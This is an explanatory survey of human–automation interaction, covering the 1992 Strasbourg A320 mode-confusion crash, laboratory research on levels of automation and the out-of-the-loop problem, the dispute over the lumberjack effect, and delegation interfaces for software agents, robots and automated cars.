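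The surprises are understandable because the diagrams of the automatic flight system's behavior fill dozens of pages, much of it for rare conditions, and pilots use simplified versions. In interviews, some described the automation as "magic". A small display shows which modes are active, but several pilots wrote in the margins of the questionnaire that they did not always look at it, although they knew they should. Reprogramming the flight management system makes the problem worse. A survey of airline pilots in AeroSafety World (2010) lists failing to notice the mode after such a change as one form of complacency. According to FlightGlobal, cockpit folklore held that "what's it doing now?" became the most common remark between pilots once glass cockpits arrived.

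### Strasbourg, 20 January 1992

An Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was flying from Lyon to Strasbourg at night, in cloud, with 96 people on board. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the crew had planned an instrument approach to runway 23, then a visual turn to land in the opposite direction on runway 05. The controller cleared them for a direct approach to runway 05, but they were too high and fast for it. When they asked for their original plan, he warned of a delay because three aircraft were about to take off. They then chose a full procedure for runway 05, and he offered radar guidance to shorten it, all within about ten minutes.

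The aircraft began its final descent 11 nautical miles from the Strasbourg radio beacon and soon afterwards hit a mountain. Eighty-seven people died.

The pilots seem to have wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. On the A320's control panel, the same knob set either an angle or a vertical speed, depending on the mode. The display showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". The rate of descent for a given angle is

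rate of descent = ground speed × tan(angle)

At 140 knots, a plausible approach speed, the aircraft covers about 14,180 feet per minute, so the intended 3.3-degree descent (tangent 0.0577) requires a descent rate of about 820 feet per minute. A rate of 3,300 feet per minute is about four times as high and corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees at that speed. At 160 knots, the intended rate would be about 930 feet per minute, still far below 3,300.

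RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, by a research group at Bielefeld University, gives heights that fit this calculation. The aircraft began descending from 5,000 feet. On a 3.3-degree path it should have been at 4,300 feet two nautical miles later, but it struck the ground there at 2,620 feet. At 3,300 feet per minute, that 2,380-foot descent takes 43 seconds, so the crew had well under a minute to notice they were descending too fast.

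Nobody established how the wrong value came about. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111* gives accidental selection of the vertical speed mode as a possible explanation, but not a conclusively proven one. *A320 Strasbourg 1992 Accident Analysis*, by Adenot and Nehme, sets out competing hypotheses. The captain may have forgotten to change from vertical speed to angle before dialling 3.3, or he may have wanted vertical speed all along and dialled 3.3 from habit, because he had used that number when briefing the approach. The Commission of Investigation could not rule out a fault in the control panel either. It did consider that the design of the controls could have contributed, according to Aviation Safety Network. Within a month of the crash, the French authorities had warned airlines about confusing the two modes, and the commission approved of this measure.

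Inexperience may have played a part. The captain had 8,806 flying hours but only 162 on the A320, which he had qualified to fly four months earlier, and the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives gives the co-pilot 61 hours on the type. Both were probably still in the period that Britannia's pilots remembered as harder work. But the captain had recognised an excessive descent less than seven weeks before, when he saw another A320's vertical speed reach 5,000 feet per minute as it was about to level off and overrode the autopilot. Adenot and Nehme note that on the approach to Strasbourg, the crew talked more about heading than about altitude and speed.

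If the mode explanation is right, the accident also shows a danger of higher-level inputs. A pilot who pushes the stick too far sees the nose drop and corrects it with the next movement. At Strasbourg, the entry set the whole descent, and the automation carried it out accurately. A mistake in a higher-level input does more damage because the input controls more, and the person who made it has less reason to keep checking the result.

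### Norman's argument about feedback

By the late 1980s, many critics blamed such problems on "overautomation". Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued instead that the fault lay in poor feedback and interaction. He presented his paper, *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989), at the Royal Society in 1989 and published it the following year. In his account, automation worked well under normal conditions but gave the crew too little information about what it was doing, so when it reached its limits, the crew first had to work out what was wrong.

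His first case was a China Airlines Boeing 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it could do no more. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. In another case, an autopilot quietly corrected for a growing imbalance caused by a fuel leak. The flight engineer mentioned an odd reading on a fuel gauge, which prompted the captain to look around and notice that the control wheel was turned to the right.

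Norman then imagines two captains. One hands the aircraft over to an autopilot, and the other to a first officer who flies by hand. From the captain's point of view, the flying is automated in both cases. But a first officer who had to correct more and more would probably say so, and the captain would start looking for the cause. If this is right, captains can give up the controls and still know what is happening, as long as whoever or whatever is flying keeps them informed.

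Norman also described a 1979 crash on Cape Cod to show that the problem could occur without automation. The first officer did not realise that the captain, who was flying, had become incapacitated, and the captain rarely answered his calls anyway. When United Airlines simulated such incapacitations, a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. Crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise what had happened and correct it. At Strasbourg, 43 seconds would have left little margin even for a good crew.

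Norman's remedy was continual, unobtrusive feedback, like the talk between experienced colleagues, but he admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it. A programmer could easily make an autopilot report unusual corrections, but the next problem would involve a different system. Fixed-threshold alarms were already too numerous and unreliable, and a machine that commented on everything would resemble a "back-seat driver". He concluded that automation was "not powerful enough" because it could take over the work but could not determine what information its supervisors needed. He allowed that making it less intelligent could also be a solution.

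### How far better feedback would help

The engine and fuel cases fit Norman's diagnosis best. In both, the autopilot turned the pilots' own control wheel, so the information was technically in the cockpit, but the wheel moved too slowly to attract attention. Norman took part in a simulator replay of the fuel leak, and the second officer missed the wheel's position even though he had read the incident report. Some later cockpits, such as the A320's, removed even this cue, because the sidesticks and thrust levers stay still while the automation flies. The Honourable Company of Air Pilots says this limits crews' awareness. The move to two-pilot crews also removed the flight engineer, the crew member whose remark had exposed the leak.

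The Strasbourg crash partly supports Norman. A display that clearly distinguished a descent angle of 3.3 degrees from a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute might have prevented the error or revealed it. But there were two pilots in the cockpit, and neither remarked on the descent in time. Together with the Cape Cod crash and United's simulations, this suggests that conversation between people is a less dependable model than Norman's imagined first officer implies.

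Clumsy automation is harder to fit into Norman's argument. Pilots reprogramming a computer during a descent need less to type and fewer steps to remember, and an extra message would compete for the same attention. His call for better "interaction" can cover this only if it includes reducing interaction at busy times, so it isn't a case for keeping pilots as busy as possible.

Feedback also can't replace practice. Norman accepted that reliance on automation may have eroded manual skills, and pilots' concern about losing flying skills scored 3.43 out of 5 in the 1998 survey. Roscoe describes first officers who left the 767 on promotion and returned to the 737 as captains. They had more difficulty scanning the instruments, controlling speed and keeping track of the situation. The difficulty eased with time, which suggests that they were partly relearning old skills. But their workload stayed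 higher than it had been in the 767, so the older cockpit was probably harder as well.

Long cruises posed the opposite problem from the runway change. Pilots' heart rates and reports indicated that they were sometimes not alert enough during automatic flight, especially at night. Roscoe found that they could rouse themselves before a descent, and many did so by reviewing the flight and thinking through problems they might meet at the destination. This was high-level interaction, but the pilots had to initiate it themselves. In 1994, a cockpit designer quoted by FlightGlobal said that "pilots have to be able to act in order to maintain awareness". He said their workload was certainly not too high and that designers might have to increase it.

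## 1995–2020: Experiments on whether automation leaves people less able to step in

Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that people who mostly watch automation would be poorly prepared to take over from it, and several accidents in the following years seemed to confirm this. But investigators could not test whether the same approach would have gone better in a less automated aircraft. From the 1990s on, researchers compared levels of automation in the laboratory. They typically had people work with an automated system, made the system fail, and measured how quickly and how well people took over.

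The experiments tested for the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people detect faults later and take over less well after watching automation than after doing the task themselves. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, name four signs of it: people miss changes, trust the computer too much, lose track of what the system is doing, and forget how to do the work by hand. One of their examples is the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit, which only one person on board survived. The crew had not set the flaps and slats for take-off, and the automatic warning they relied on failed.

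Someone who has lost track of the system lacks situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Mica Endsley measured it by freezing a simulation at random moments and questioning the person about the situation. An air traffic controller might be asked where each aircraft is, which two are on conflicting courses and when they will meet.

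### The case for intermediate levels

In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that uses stored knowledge to recommend a choice. They compared five arrangements, in which people decided alone, received advice, approved the system's choice before it took effect, could veto it, or left everything to the system. Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to decide without it.

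Where people had poor situation awareness, they also took longer to make decisions after the failure. Awareness was worst under full automation, and people who kept some part in the decisions lost less of it. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from working out answers to passively receiving them. Workload ratings did not differ reliably between levels of automation, so the people with the least awareness did not have a noticeably lighter workload.

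This is the main argument for intermediate levels of automation. Like Bainbridge, Kaber and Endsley object to designers who automate as much as they can and leave the operator whatever remains. Companies like to automate this way because it reduces workload and therefore staff. If the operator instead keeps a regular part of the work, she should stay alert and be able to catch the computer's bad decisions, while the computer still speeds up the routine work. In effect, Kaber and Endsley were recommending more human interaction than the technology required.

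### Ten levels and thirty students

To test the idea, Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, defined ten levels of automation. They divided the task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and each level assigns these parts to the person, the computer or both. Sheridan and Verplank's older ten-level scale instead grades who controls a single decision.

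| Level | Generates options | Selects one | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | person | person | person |
| 2. Action support | person | person | both |
| 3. Batch processing | person | person | computer |
| 4. Shared control | both | person | both |
| 5. Decision support | both | person | computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | both | both | computer |
| 7. Rigid system | computer | person | computer |
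| 8. Automated decision making | both | computer | computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | computer | computer | computer |
| 10. Full automation | computer | computer | computer |

The only difference between the last two levels is that the person still shares the monitoring at level 9. "Supervisory control" therefore has a much narrower meaning here than in Sheridan's work, where the supervisor also plans and teaches.

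Thirty students watched coloured boxes of different sizes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for any that reached the centre. There were always too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation cut out three times, leaving the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the simulation froze three times while the student answered questions.

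While the automation worked, the students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they did all the thinking and the computer helped to carry out their choices. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. But the fewest boxes slipped through at levels 7 and 8, where the computer helped to plan or did all the planning, and the most slipped through under manual control.

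When the automation cut out, students recovered better if they had been helping to carry out the actions. Recovery was slowest after levels 3 and 8, in which students lined up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley think these students were concentrating on future boxes and paid too little attention to the present. The students had been busy at a higher level of control, arranging a queue instead of hitting targets one by one. This result counts against the idea that keeping people occupied at a higher level also keeps them ready to return to a lower one.

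The results for awareness were nearly the reverse of those from 1995. Students understood the situation best when the computer made the selection or shared in it, including under full automation. Their workload was lower when the computer did the selecting. Kaber and Endsley suggest that students who had to plan, monitor and select had too little time left to look at the boxes. Whether taking part in decisions improves awareness may therefore depend on how much spare time people have.

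Neither experiment can reproduce a quiet night shift. People have good reason to stay alert when automation fails three times in ten minutes, but a plant operator may wait months for a failure. The 1999 data were also limited. Thirty students had two failure trials each, for a total of 60, or about six per level of automation if Endsley and Kaber spread them evenly.

### Four stages, each with its own degree of automation

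In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model that most later studies use. In it, designers can automate each of the four stages of a task (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) to a different degree, so a system has four levels of automation instead of one.

In a hospital, a monitor might pick out a patient's abnormal signs, a program might combine them into a diagnosis, a doctor might choose a treatment and an automatic pump might deliver the drug. Automation is then high at every stage except the choice of treatment, which is left entirely to the doctor. Alternatively, the doctor could make the diagnosis and a program could choose the treatment.

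High automation and an active person can therefore coexist in one task if they handle different stages. Like the ten-level scale, though, the model leaves out how often decisions come up. One patient might need two decisions a day, while a ward of 40 similar patients would need 80. The stages are also less separate in practice than in the model. A doctor who sees only the signs the monitor selected still makes the decision herself, but the monitor has limited the information she bases it on.

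*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment with a similar division. Under partial automation, a computer located and identified targets, and the pilot decided whether to release a weapon. Pilots followed their course more accurately with partial or full automation than under manual control. But they responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, so making the final decision seems to have kept them more attentive. Their response times are only indirect evidence of how well they would have taken over.

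### The lumberjack effect

Individual experiments gave conflicting results, and most were too small to be conclusive on their own. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. They were testing what *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) calls the lumberjack effect: the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. The prediction is that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails.

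The original articles rarely gave effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used rankings. For each experiment, the four researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation, ranked them again by results, and compared the two orders using Kendall's tau. Without ties, this is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau ranges from −1 to 1. Four systems form six pairs, so if five pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. The researchers treated systems as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

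Tau shows how consistently results rise or fall with automation, but not by how much. An experiment with two systems yields a tau of 1 whether the more automated one saves a second or an hour, as long as the difference is significant. These were the averages:

| Measure, as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau | Individual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while automation works | 16 | 0.51 | 12 better, 3 no relation, 1 worse |
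| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 no relation, 1 better |
| Performance on a second task meanwhile | 8 | 0.29 | 3 better, 5 no relation |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher |

The gain in routine performance is the best supported of these findings. The loss after a breakdown is less consistent, but it is in the direction Bainbridge expected. In eight of the nine experiments that measured both, tau was higher for routine performance than for performance after a breakdown, and in the ninth it was zero for both.

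The evidence on workload is weaker than the published table suggests. The table gives a probability of 0.056 of getting such an average by chance, but its test statistic (t = −1.28, from 12 experiments) corresponds to about 0.11. The meta-analysis may also have the wrong sign for Endsley and Kaber's experiment. It records workload as rising strongly with automation (0.80), although Endsley and Kaber reported lower workload when the computer made the selection. If so, the average should be −0.38.

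The meta-analysis also examined where along the four stages the losses grow. Six experiments compared automation that only gathers and analyses information with automation that also selects an action. Average tau in these experiments was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown, far worse than the −0.34 overall. The proposed explanation is that choosing an action oneself makes the situation easier to remember and understand, so people are less prepared for a breakdown when the automation has been choosing for them.

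Some have used that −0.90 to argue for leaving decisions to people, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers conducted both, and two of those researchers also worked on the meta-analysis. The boundary between analysing and deciding is plausible and fits the 1995 result, but two experiments from one team are not enough to establish it.

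Nor did the meta-analysis find a safe middle. Each increase in automation seemed to bring some gain and some added risk, which casts doubt on intermediate levels as a general recipe. A designer has to weigh the two. Suppose that a more automated system saves b on each job that goes well and costs an extra c when it fails, and that it fails with probability p. More automation is worthwhile on average if

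(1 − p) × b > p × c

If automation saves two minutes per job and fails once in 1,000 jobs, it saves time overall unless each failure adds more than 1,998 minutes, or about 33 hours. No saving in minutes would make up for a lost aircraft. Tau isn't measured in minutes, so the meta-analysis doesn't provide the time saved per job (b) or lost per failure (c). Designers can learn from it that there is a trade-off, but not how much to automate.

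### The dispute over levels of automation

David Kaber, who had designed the ten levels with Endsley, reopened the question in an article for the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which published several responses. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, report that he admitted individual experiments gave inconsistent results. They say he wanted more detailed models but opposed discarding levels, which he considered useful and the best that researchers could then offer designers.

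Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, whose research used realistic simulators of industrial plants, were ready to consider doing that. They pointed out that 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had tested only students. Of the remaining four, one tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise, another gave military personnel a futuristic task that only partly matched their experience, and the other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots.

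Average tau for routine performance was 0.66 in the student experiments and 0.05 in the other four. The second average means little because it combines values as different as 1 for the pilots, 0 for the controllers, and −0.82 for one of the military groups. Of these four experiments, only the one with controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it detected no effect of automation on any measure. The meta-analysis therefore provided hardly any evidence for or against the trade-off among professionals.

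Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that anyone could rank real systems from less to more automated. A US Federal Aviation Administration working group had found that several airlines started with a strict hierarchy of levels for their pilots but dropped it because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features independently and in different combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, Jamieson heard a speaker whose technical group had studied the levels over five or six meetings ask whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody said yes.

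The argument about airlines weakens the case for a single ladder more than the case for the four-stage model, which allows different combinations. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a separate ladder for each function will end up describing unique cases instead of predicting anything. They also found no guidance in this research on practical questions, including whether operators should deal with many separate automated systems or with one that coordinates the rest, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should handle the exchange with the automation. These decisions could greatly change how much interaction a person has, even if the degree of automation stays the same.

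Wickens (2017) replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Endsley also defended levels of automation in her 2018 contribution to the journal, *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design*, which appears in a publication list from SA Technologies.

### The nuclear control room

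In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), the critics Jamieson and Skraaning reported their own test of expert operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the workings of an entire nuclear plant. Their brief 2018 account of licensed operators working with four levels of procedure automation probably describes the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

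Wickens and colleagues describe an experiment in which eight crews of operators ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. A computerised procedure system could help them, and each crew worked without this automation and with three increasing degrees of it. At some point a valve would fail to close, and the researchers compared how well crews found and managed the fault under the four conditions. To measure situation awareness, they asked operators how important various plant parameters were at the time. Operators also rated how far out of the loop they had been.

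Crews handled the faults about equally well at every degree of automation, and their awareness scores improved as automation increased. In 2018 Jamieson and Skraaning had called the improvement a large effect. But in their own ratings, the operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not suffered. They concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

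Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most serious is that the valve that failed was part of the plant, while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself stops or gives wrong advice, such as proposing the wrong step. A system that helps crews manage faults might well improve their performance as long as it works. This objection seems correct, but the study is still useful, because operators have to deal with broken valves as well as broken software, and more automated procedures did not visibly hinder these crews.

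The second objection is that the questions may have measured general knowledge of the plant instead of awareness of its current state, since an operator can know a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. Third, Wickens and colleagues thought the operators' ratings deserved more weight because the ratings addressed the research question directly. Ratings can mislead, since people may say they were out of the loop simply because they could see the computer doing more. But these ratings are hard to dismiss when the study's awareness measure is in dispute.

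They also questioned whether eight crews were enough to detect a difference. If automation had no effect, each crew would be equally likely to do better or worse with more of it. The probability that at least seven of the eight would lean the same way is then

2 × (8 + 1) / 2⁸ = 0.07

Even if seven of the eight crews did worse, a simple count would not reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. An analysis that also uses the size of the differences can detect more, but it would still miss modest effects unless the crews were very similar. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether gains in normal operation came with losses during failures.

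Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five objections in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They stood by their sceptical conclusion and said the critique had misrepresented their work on one point. In 2024 they returned to the first objection with a classification of the ways automation can fail, which drew 15 commentaries.

Finding no difference in eight crews is weak evidence that there is none, so Wickens and colleagues have the stronger argument about what this one study proves. But Jamieson and Skraaning are more convincing that the burden of proof lies with those who apply laboratory results to complex workplaces. Students who learned a task an hour earlier have no years of practice to fall back on and nothing at stake. Experiments on them can establish that automation causes takeover problems in simple tasks, but not how serious those problems are for a licensed crew. Wickens and colleagues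 themselves call the model's application to complex workplaces an open question. An experiment could answer it by giving many experienced crews a system that usually works, letting it fail without warning, and measuring their performance before and after.

Recruiting that many crews is difficult, so researchers want to know when students can replace them. *Novices as models of expert operators* summarises experiments at a US nuclear regulator's test facility, in which students and experts used versions of a control-room interface. When the tasks were suitably adapted, the two groups experienced comparable mental demands. This supports using students to look for workload problems, but the studies had not yet extended the method to automation. Students might also recover from a failure less well than experts, because that may be when experience helps most.

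### Evidence from driving

Driving studies avoid the shortage of experts, because millions of people have years of practice. They also separate the effect of automation from the effect of what people do with the time it frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviews studies of cars that control only their speed and distance and of cars that also steer. With both, drivers who took up other tasks had poorer situation awareness than people driving manually. A driver using adaptive cruise control still has to watch the road to steer, so on this account the important step is automating steering, because drivers can then stop paying attention to the road.

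Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, present a meta-analysis of the later studies of partly automated cars. They report that some studies found workload at an unsuitable level, while others found it similar to that of manual driving. Some also found that drivers look away from the road much more often once the system is on. The meta-analysis covers workload, gaze and other activities, so it bears on how attentive drivers are, but it does not test whether a higher degree of automation makes them worse at taking over after a failure.

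The dispute has therefore stayed roughly where it was in 2020, although some researchers write as if there were no dispute. Johnson (2025), for example, cites the 2014 meta-analysis for "clear trade-offs" in a paper on industrial work, although Jamieson and Skraaning had questioned the meta-analysis for that kind of setting.

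## From 1997: Giving machines manoeuvres and plans instead of movements

Most of the experiments on levels of automation gave people a fixed share of the work and then made the machine fail. Other researchers studied what commands people should be able to give a machine, and how detailed those commands should be. Two computer scientists debated this in public in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) prints excerpts. They were discussing office and home computers, but much the same disagreement came up later over cars.

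Ben Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which users point at objects on the screen, see the effect of each action within a tenth of a second and can undo it. He showed a program that plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long they had waited for a decision on their treatment. Some odd lines on the plot turned out to be groups brought in on the same day after drug raids. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that people spot at once. His main concern was responsibility, and he argued that users who understand and control what a program does can answer for the result.

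Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, defended software agents, programs that learn a user's interests and act while the user does something else. One of her group's agents, Kasbah, bought and sold second-hand goods. A seller could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, take up to two months and hold out until near the end. Maes argued that people with too much to do have to delegate. She did not know exactly how a mechanic would repair her car, and was happy to give up control over such details if the job got done.

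The seller's four instructions give her a good deal of control over the sale, but then she has nothing to do for two months. Shneiderman's users stay busy, but by searching the data themselves. Neither example has a machine doing most of the work while a person stays busy at a higher level.

The two ended up closer than they had started. Maes said that agents should complement direct manipulation and that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman accepted that clever algorithms could work out of sight, as long as the part the user sees stays predictable. Their remaining disagreement was partly about which tasks they had in mind. Maes had chosen applications where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, does little harm. When someone in the audience asked about cockpits, Shneiderman replied that operators who cannot predict what automation will do tend to switch it off.

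### When to act, ask or wait

An agent has to guess what its user wants, and Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives a rule for what the agent should do when the guess is uncertain. Horvitz worked at Microsoft on LookOut, an addition to the company's email and calendar program. Its developers initially trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut analysed each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or wait.

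Each option has one value if the user wants the service and another if not. With p as the probability that the user wants it, the expected utility of an option is

EU(option) = p × U(option, wanted) + (1 − p) × U(option, unwanted)

and the program picks the option with the highest result. Horvitz gives no worked numbers, so the utilities below are invented.

| Option | Utility if the user wants an appointment | Utility if not |
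|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Suppose LookOut puts the probability at 60 per cent. Acting is then worth 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, asking 0.86 and waiting 0.58, so LookOut should ask. With these utilities, waiting is best below 25 per cent, asking between 25 and 75 per cent, and acting above 75 per cent.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted appointment window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else. Lowering its utility from 0.5 to 0.2 to reflect this raises the threshold for acting from 75 to about 86 per cent. LookOut's users could also set the thresholds themselves to control how often the program bothered them.

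The rule makes interaction depend on the machine's uncertainty. Suppose a user opens 100 messages. A version of LookOut that could not tell them apart, and gave each a probability of 50 per cent, would ask 100 questions, while one that could always tell them apart with certainty would ask none. Better automation means less interaction, and Horvitz's rule treats this as a gain because it counts each question as a burden on the user. The rule has no term for keeping the user informed or in practice, which mattered little for appointments but had been Bainbridge's main worry about industrial plants.

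### Calling a play

LookOut offers one kind of service, and in its automatic modes the program determines when to provide it. Delegation interfaces let the operator choose both when to hand over a task and how much of it to specify. A leading example is Playbook, which Christopher Miller and others developed for unmanned vehicles. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) addresses settings where one or a few people control several vehicles. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller argues that as vehicles become more capable and fewer people control them, operators need to move from fine-grained control with fast loops to delegation.

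The name comes from team sports. A coach calls a play by name and the players know their parts, though the coach can add that one of them should go left this time. According to *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007), by Miller and Raja Parasuraman, a machine must share a hierarchical model of the task with its supervisor to work like this. A play called "inspect the building" might consist of approaching, circling and returning, and circling might have a height, a distance and a direction. The supervisor can call the play and leave the rest to the machine, or go down the hierarchy and specify any part of it.

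Miller and Parasuraman describe a trade-off between the operator's workload, the machine's unpredictability and the competence of operator and machine together, meaning their ability to do the right thing in a wide range of situations. Suppose a play leaves six details open, with two options for each, giving 64 ways to carry it out. An operator who only calls the play makes one input, but any of the 64 may follow. If she also fixes four details, she makes five inputs and four possibilities remain. Fixing all six takes seven inputs and removes the uncertainty, but she has to know which options are right. A designer could instead build in one fixed version, which would need one input and be entirely predictable but would suit fewer situations.

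A flexible interface lets operators choose their own position in this trade-off. The hope is that they will specify more when they have time and less when they are busy, but Sinaiko's 1972 findings suggest that busy people may not delegate more.

*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) reports three experiments with RoboFlag, a simulated game in which each side tries to capture the other's flag. Each participant used a simple form of Playbook to supervise up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Participants controlled their robots by calling plays, by setting waypoints to pass through, or by doing both. Setting three waypoints for each of eight robots takes 24 inputs, while a suitable play might take only one.

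The main finding was that the flexible interface improved the combined performance of the person and the robots. This supports giving operators both kinds of command, but a better result in the game does not show how busy the operators were. In a 2007 report, the company Perceptronics Solutions considered delegation interfaces useful for supervising several vehicles, but noted that there was little experimental work on such supervision. How many robots one person can manage is a separate problem with its own research.

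Plays also help mainly in the situations they were written for. Researchers later began to test what happens when no play fits, or when one fits only poorly. An operator who relies on plays may then have to set waypoints without recent practice. This is the same takeover problem Bainbridge described, at a slightly higher level of control.

### Horses and manoeuvres

A car on a road has less freedom than a team of robots, but its passenger may be the only person available to correct it. Frank Flemisch and others proposed in 2003 that people could guide automated vehicles as riders guide horses. A horse avoids trees without instructions, and horse and rider can each feel through the reins what the other is doing. This H-metaphor describes a range of control, from a tight rein, where the rider directs the horse closely, to a loose rein, where the horse does more by itself. *Biologically Inspired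 Automotive User Interfaces for Partially and Highly Automated Maneuver Gestures* (Herzberger, Usai and colleagues, 2022) adds a "secured rein" and matches the three to assisted, partially automated and highly automated driving.

A driver can come into conflict with a car's automation, as a rider can with a horse. In *Automation spectrum, inner / outer compatibility and other potentially useful human factors concepts*, Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008) describe a fork in the road where the driver wants to go left but the automation would go right. They suggest a quick negotiation, partly through forces on the controls. A separate part of the software could moderate the negotiation and decide if time ran out. They use "highly automated" for vehicles in which a person usually still takes an active part in control, so their definition of high automation includes human activity.

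Conduct-by-Wire, which Hermann Winner and Stephan Hakuli proposed in 2006, moves the driver to a higher level of control. The driver selects a manoeuvre, such as a left lane change, and the car chooses the speed and steering angle. *User-Defined Voice and Mid-Air Gesture Commands for Maneuver-based Interventions in Automated Vehicles* (Detjen, Faltaous and colleagues, 2019) uses a catalogue of nine such commands: start, go straight, turn right or left, change lane to the right or left, stop at a line, stop at the roadside, and park. These are enough for a complete trip on country roads and motorways. To overtake, the driver combines a left lane change, a change of speed and a lane change back.

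The two concepts overlap, since riders also give short signals that start a whole sequence, such as a canter. Herzberger and colleagues built on this. In their design, the car displays the manoeuvres currently possible, and the driver requests one with a gesture on the steering wheel. The car carries out the manoeuvre if it is safe and legal, and the driver can cancel it with a gesture in the opposite direction.

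### Errors with gestures and voice commands

Herzberger and colleagues tested the design with 26 people in a driving simulator. Participants drove by hand and with two kinds of gesture, either pushing and twisting the wheel or swiping a hand along it. They used each kind of gesture at two levels of automation. At the lower level, which the car industry calls SAE level 2, they had to supervise and keep at least one hand on the wheel. At the higher, level 3 or 4, the car could drive itself for a time. The route included a junction, a motorway, roadworks and a car park.

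The car responded correctly to most gestures, either carrying out the manoeuvre or refusing it because it was unsafe. In every condition, drivers managed more than three-quarters of the situations as intended, sometimes after several attempts.

Errors were concentrated at level 2, where drivers used the wheel for both steering and gestures. The car often misread forward and backward swipes, because the hand that had to stay on the wheel could make a one-handed gesture look like a two-handed one. Some drivers twisted the wheel too gently to trigger a lane change and slowly steered into the next lane by hand instead. These errors closely resemble the mode errors in cockpits.

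Drivers preferred twisting and pushing to swiping at both levels of automation. At level 3 or 4 they also preferred twisting and pushing to driving by hand, but at level 2 they preferred driving by hand to any gesture. There, the car does most of the driving while the driver is still fully occupied, so this result is a problem for anyone who wants to combine high automation with intensive human interaction. However, it comes from a stationary simulator and a first version of the technology.

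Detjen and colleagues asked 20 people to invent their own commands. The participants sat in a parked Tesla and watched a video of an automated drive. When a symbol for a manoeuvre appeared, they responded with whatever words or hand gesture seemed natural. Voice commands averaged 0.88 seconds and gestures 2.76 seconds. At 100 km/h, a driver who decides 100 metres before an exit to leave the motorway has 3.6 seconds, so the car would have less than a second after an average gesture to recognise it and react.

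Fourteen of the 20 preferred voice. Voice scored 4.65 on a six-point acceptance scale and gestures scored 3.3. The comparison of times is less reliable than it looks, because Detjen and colleagues translated the spoken commands from German into English and timed a computer voice reading them. For gestures, they timed real people, some of whom held a "stop" gesture until the car in the video had stopped. The video did not respond to the commands, so the study cannot show how often a real car would have misunderstood them.

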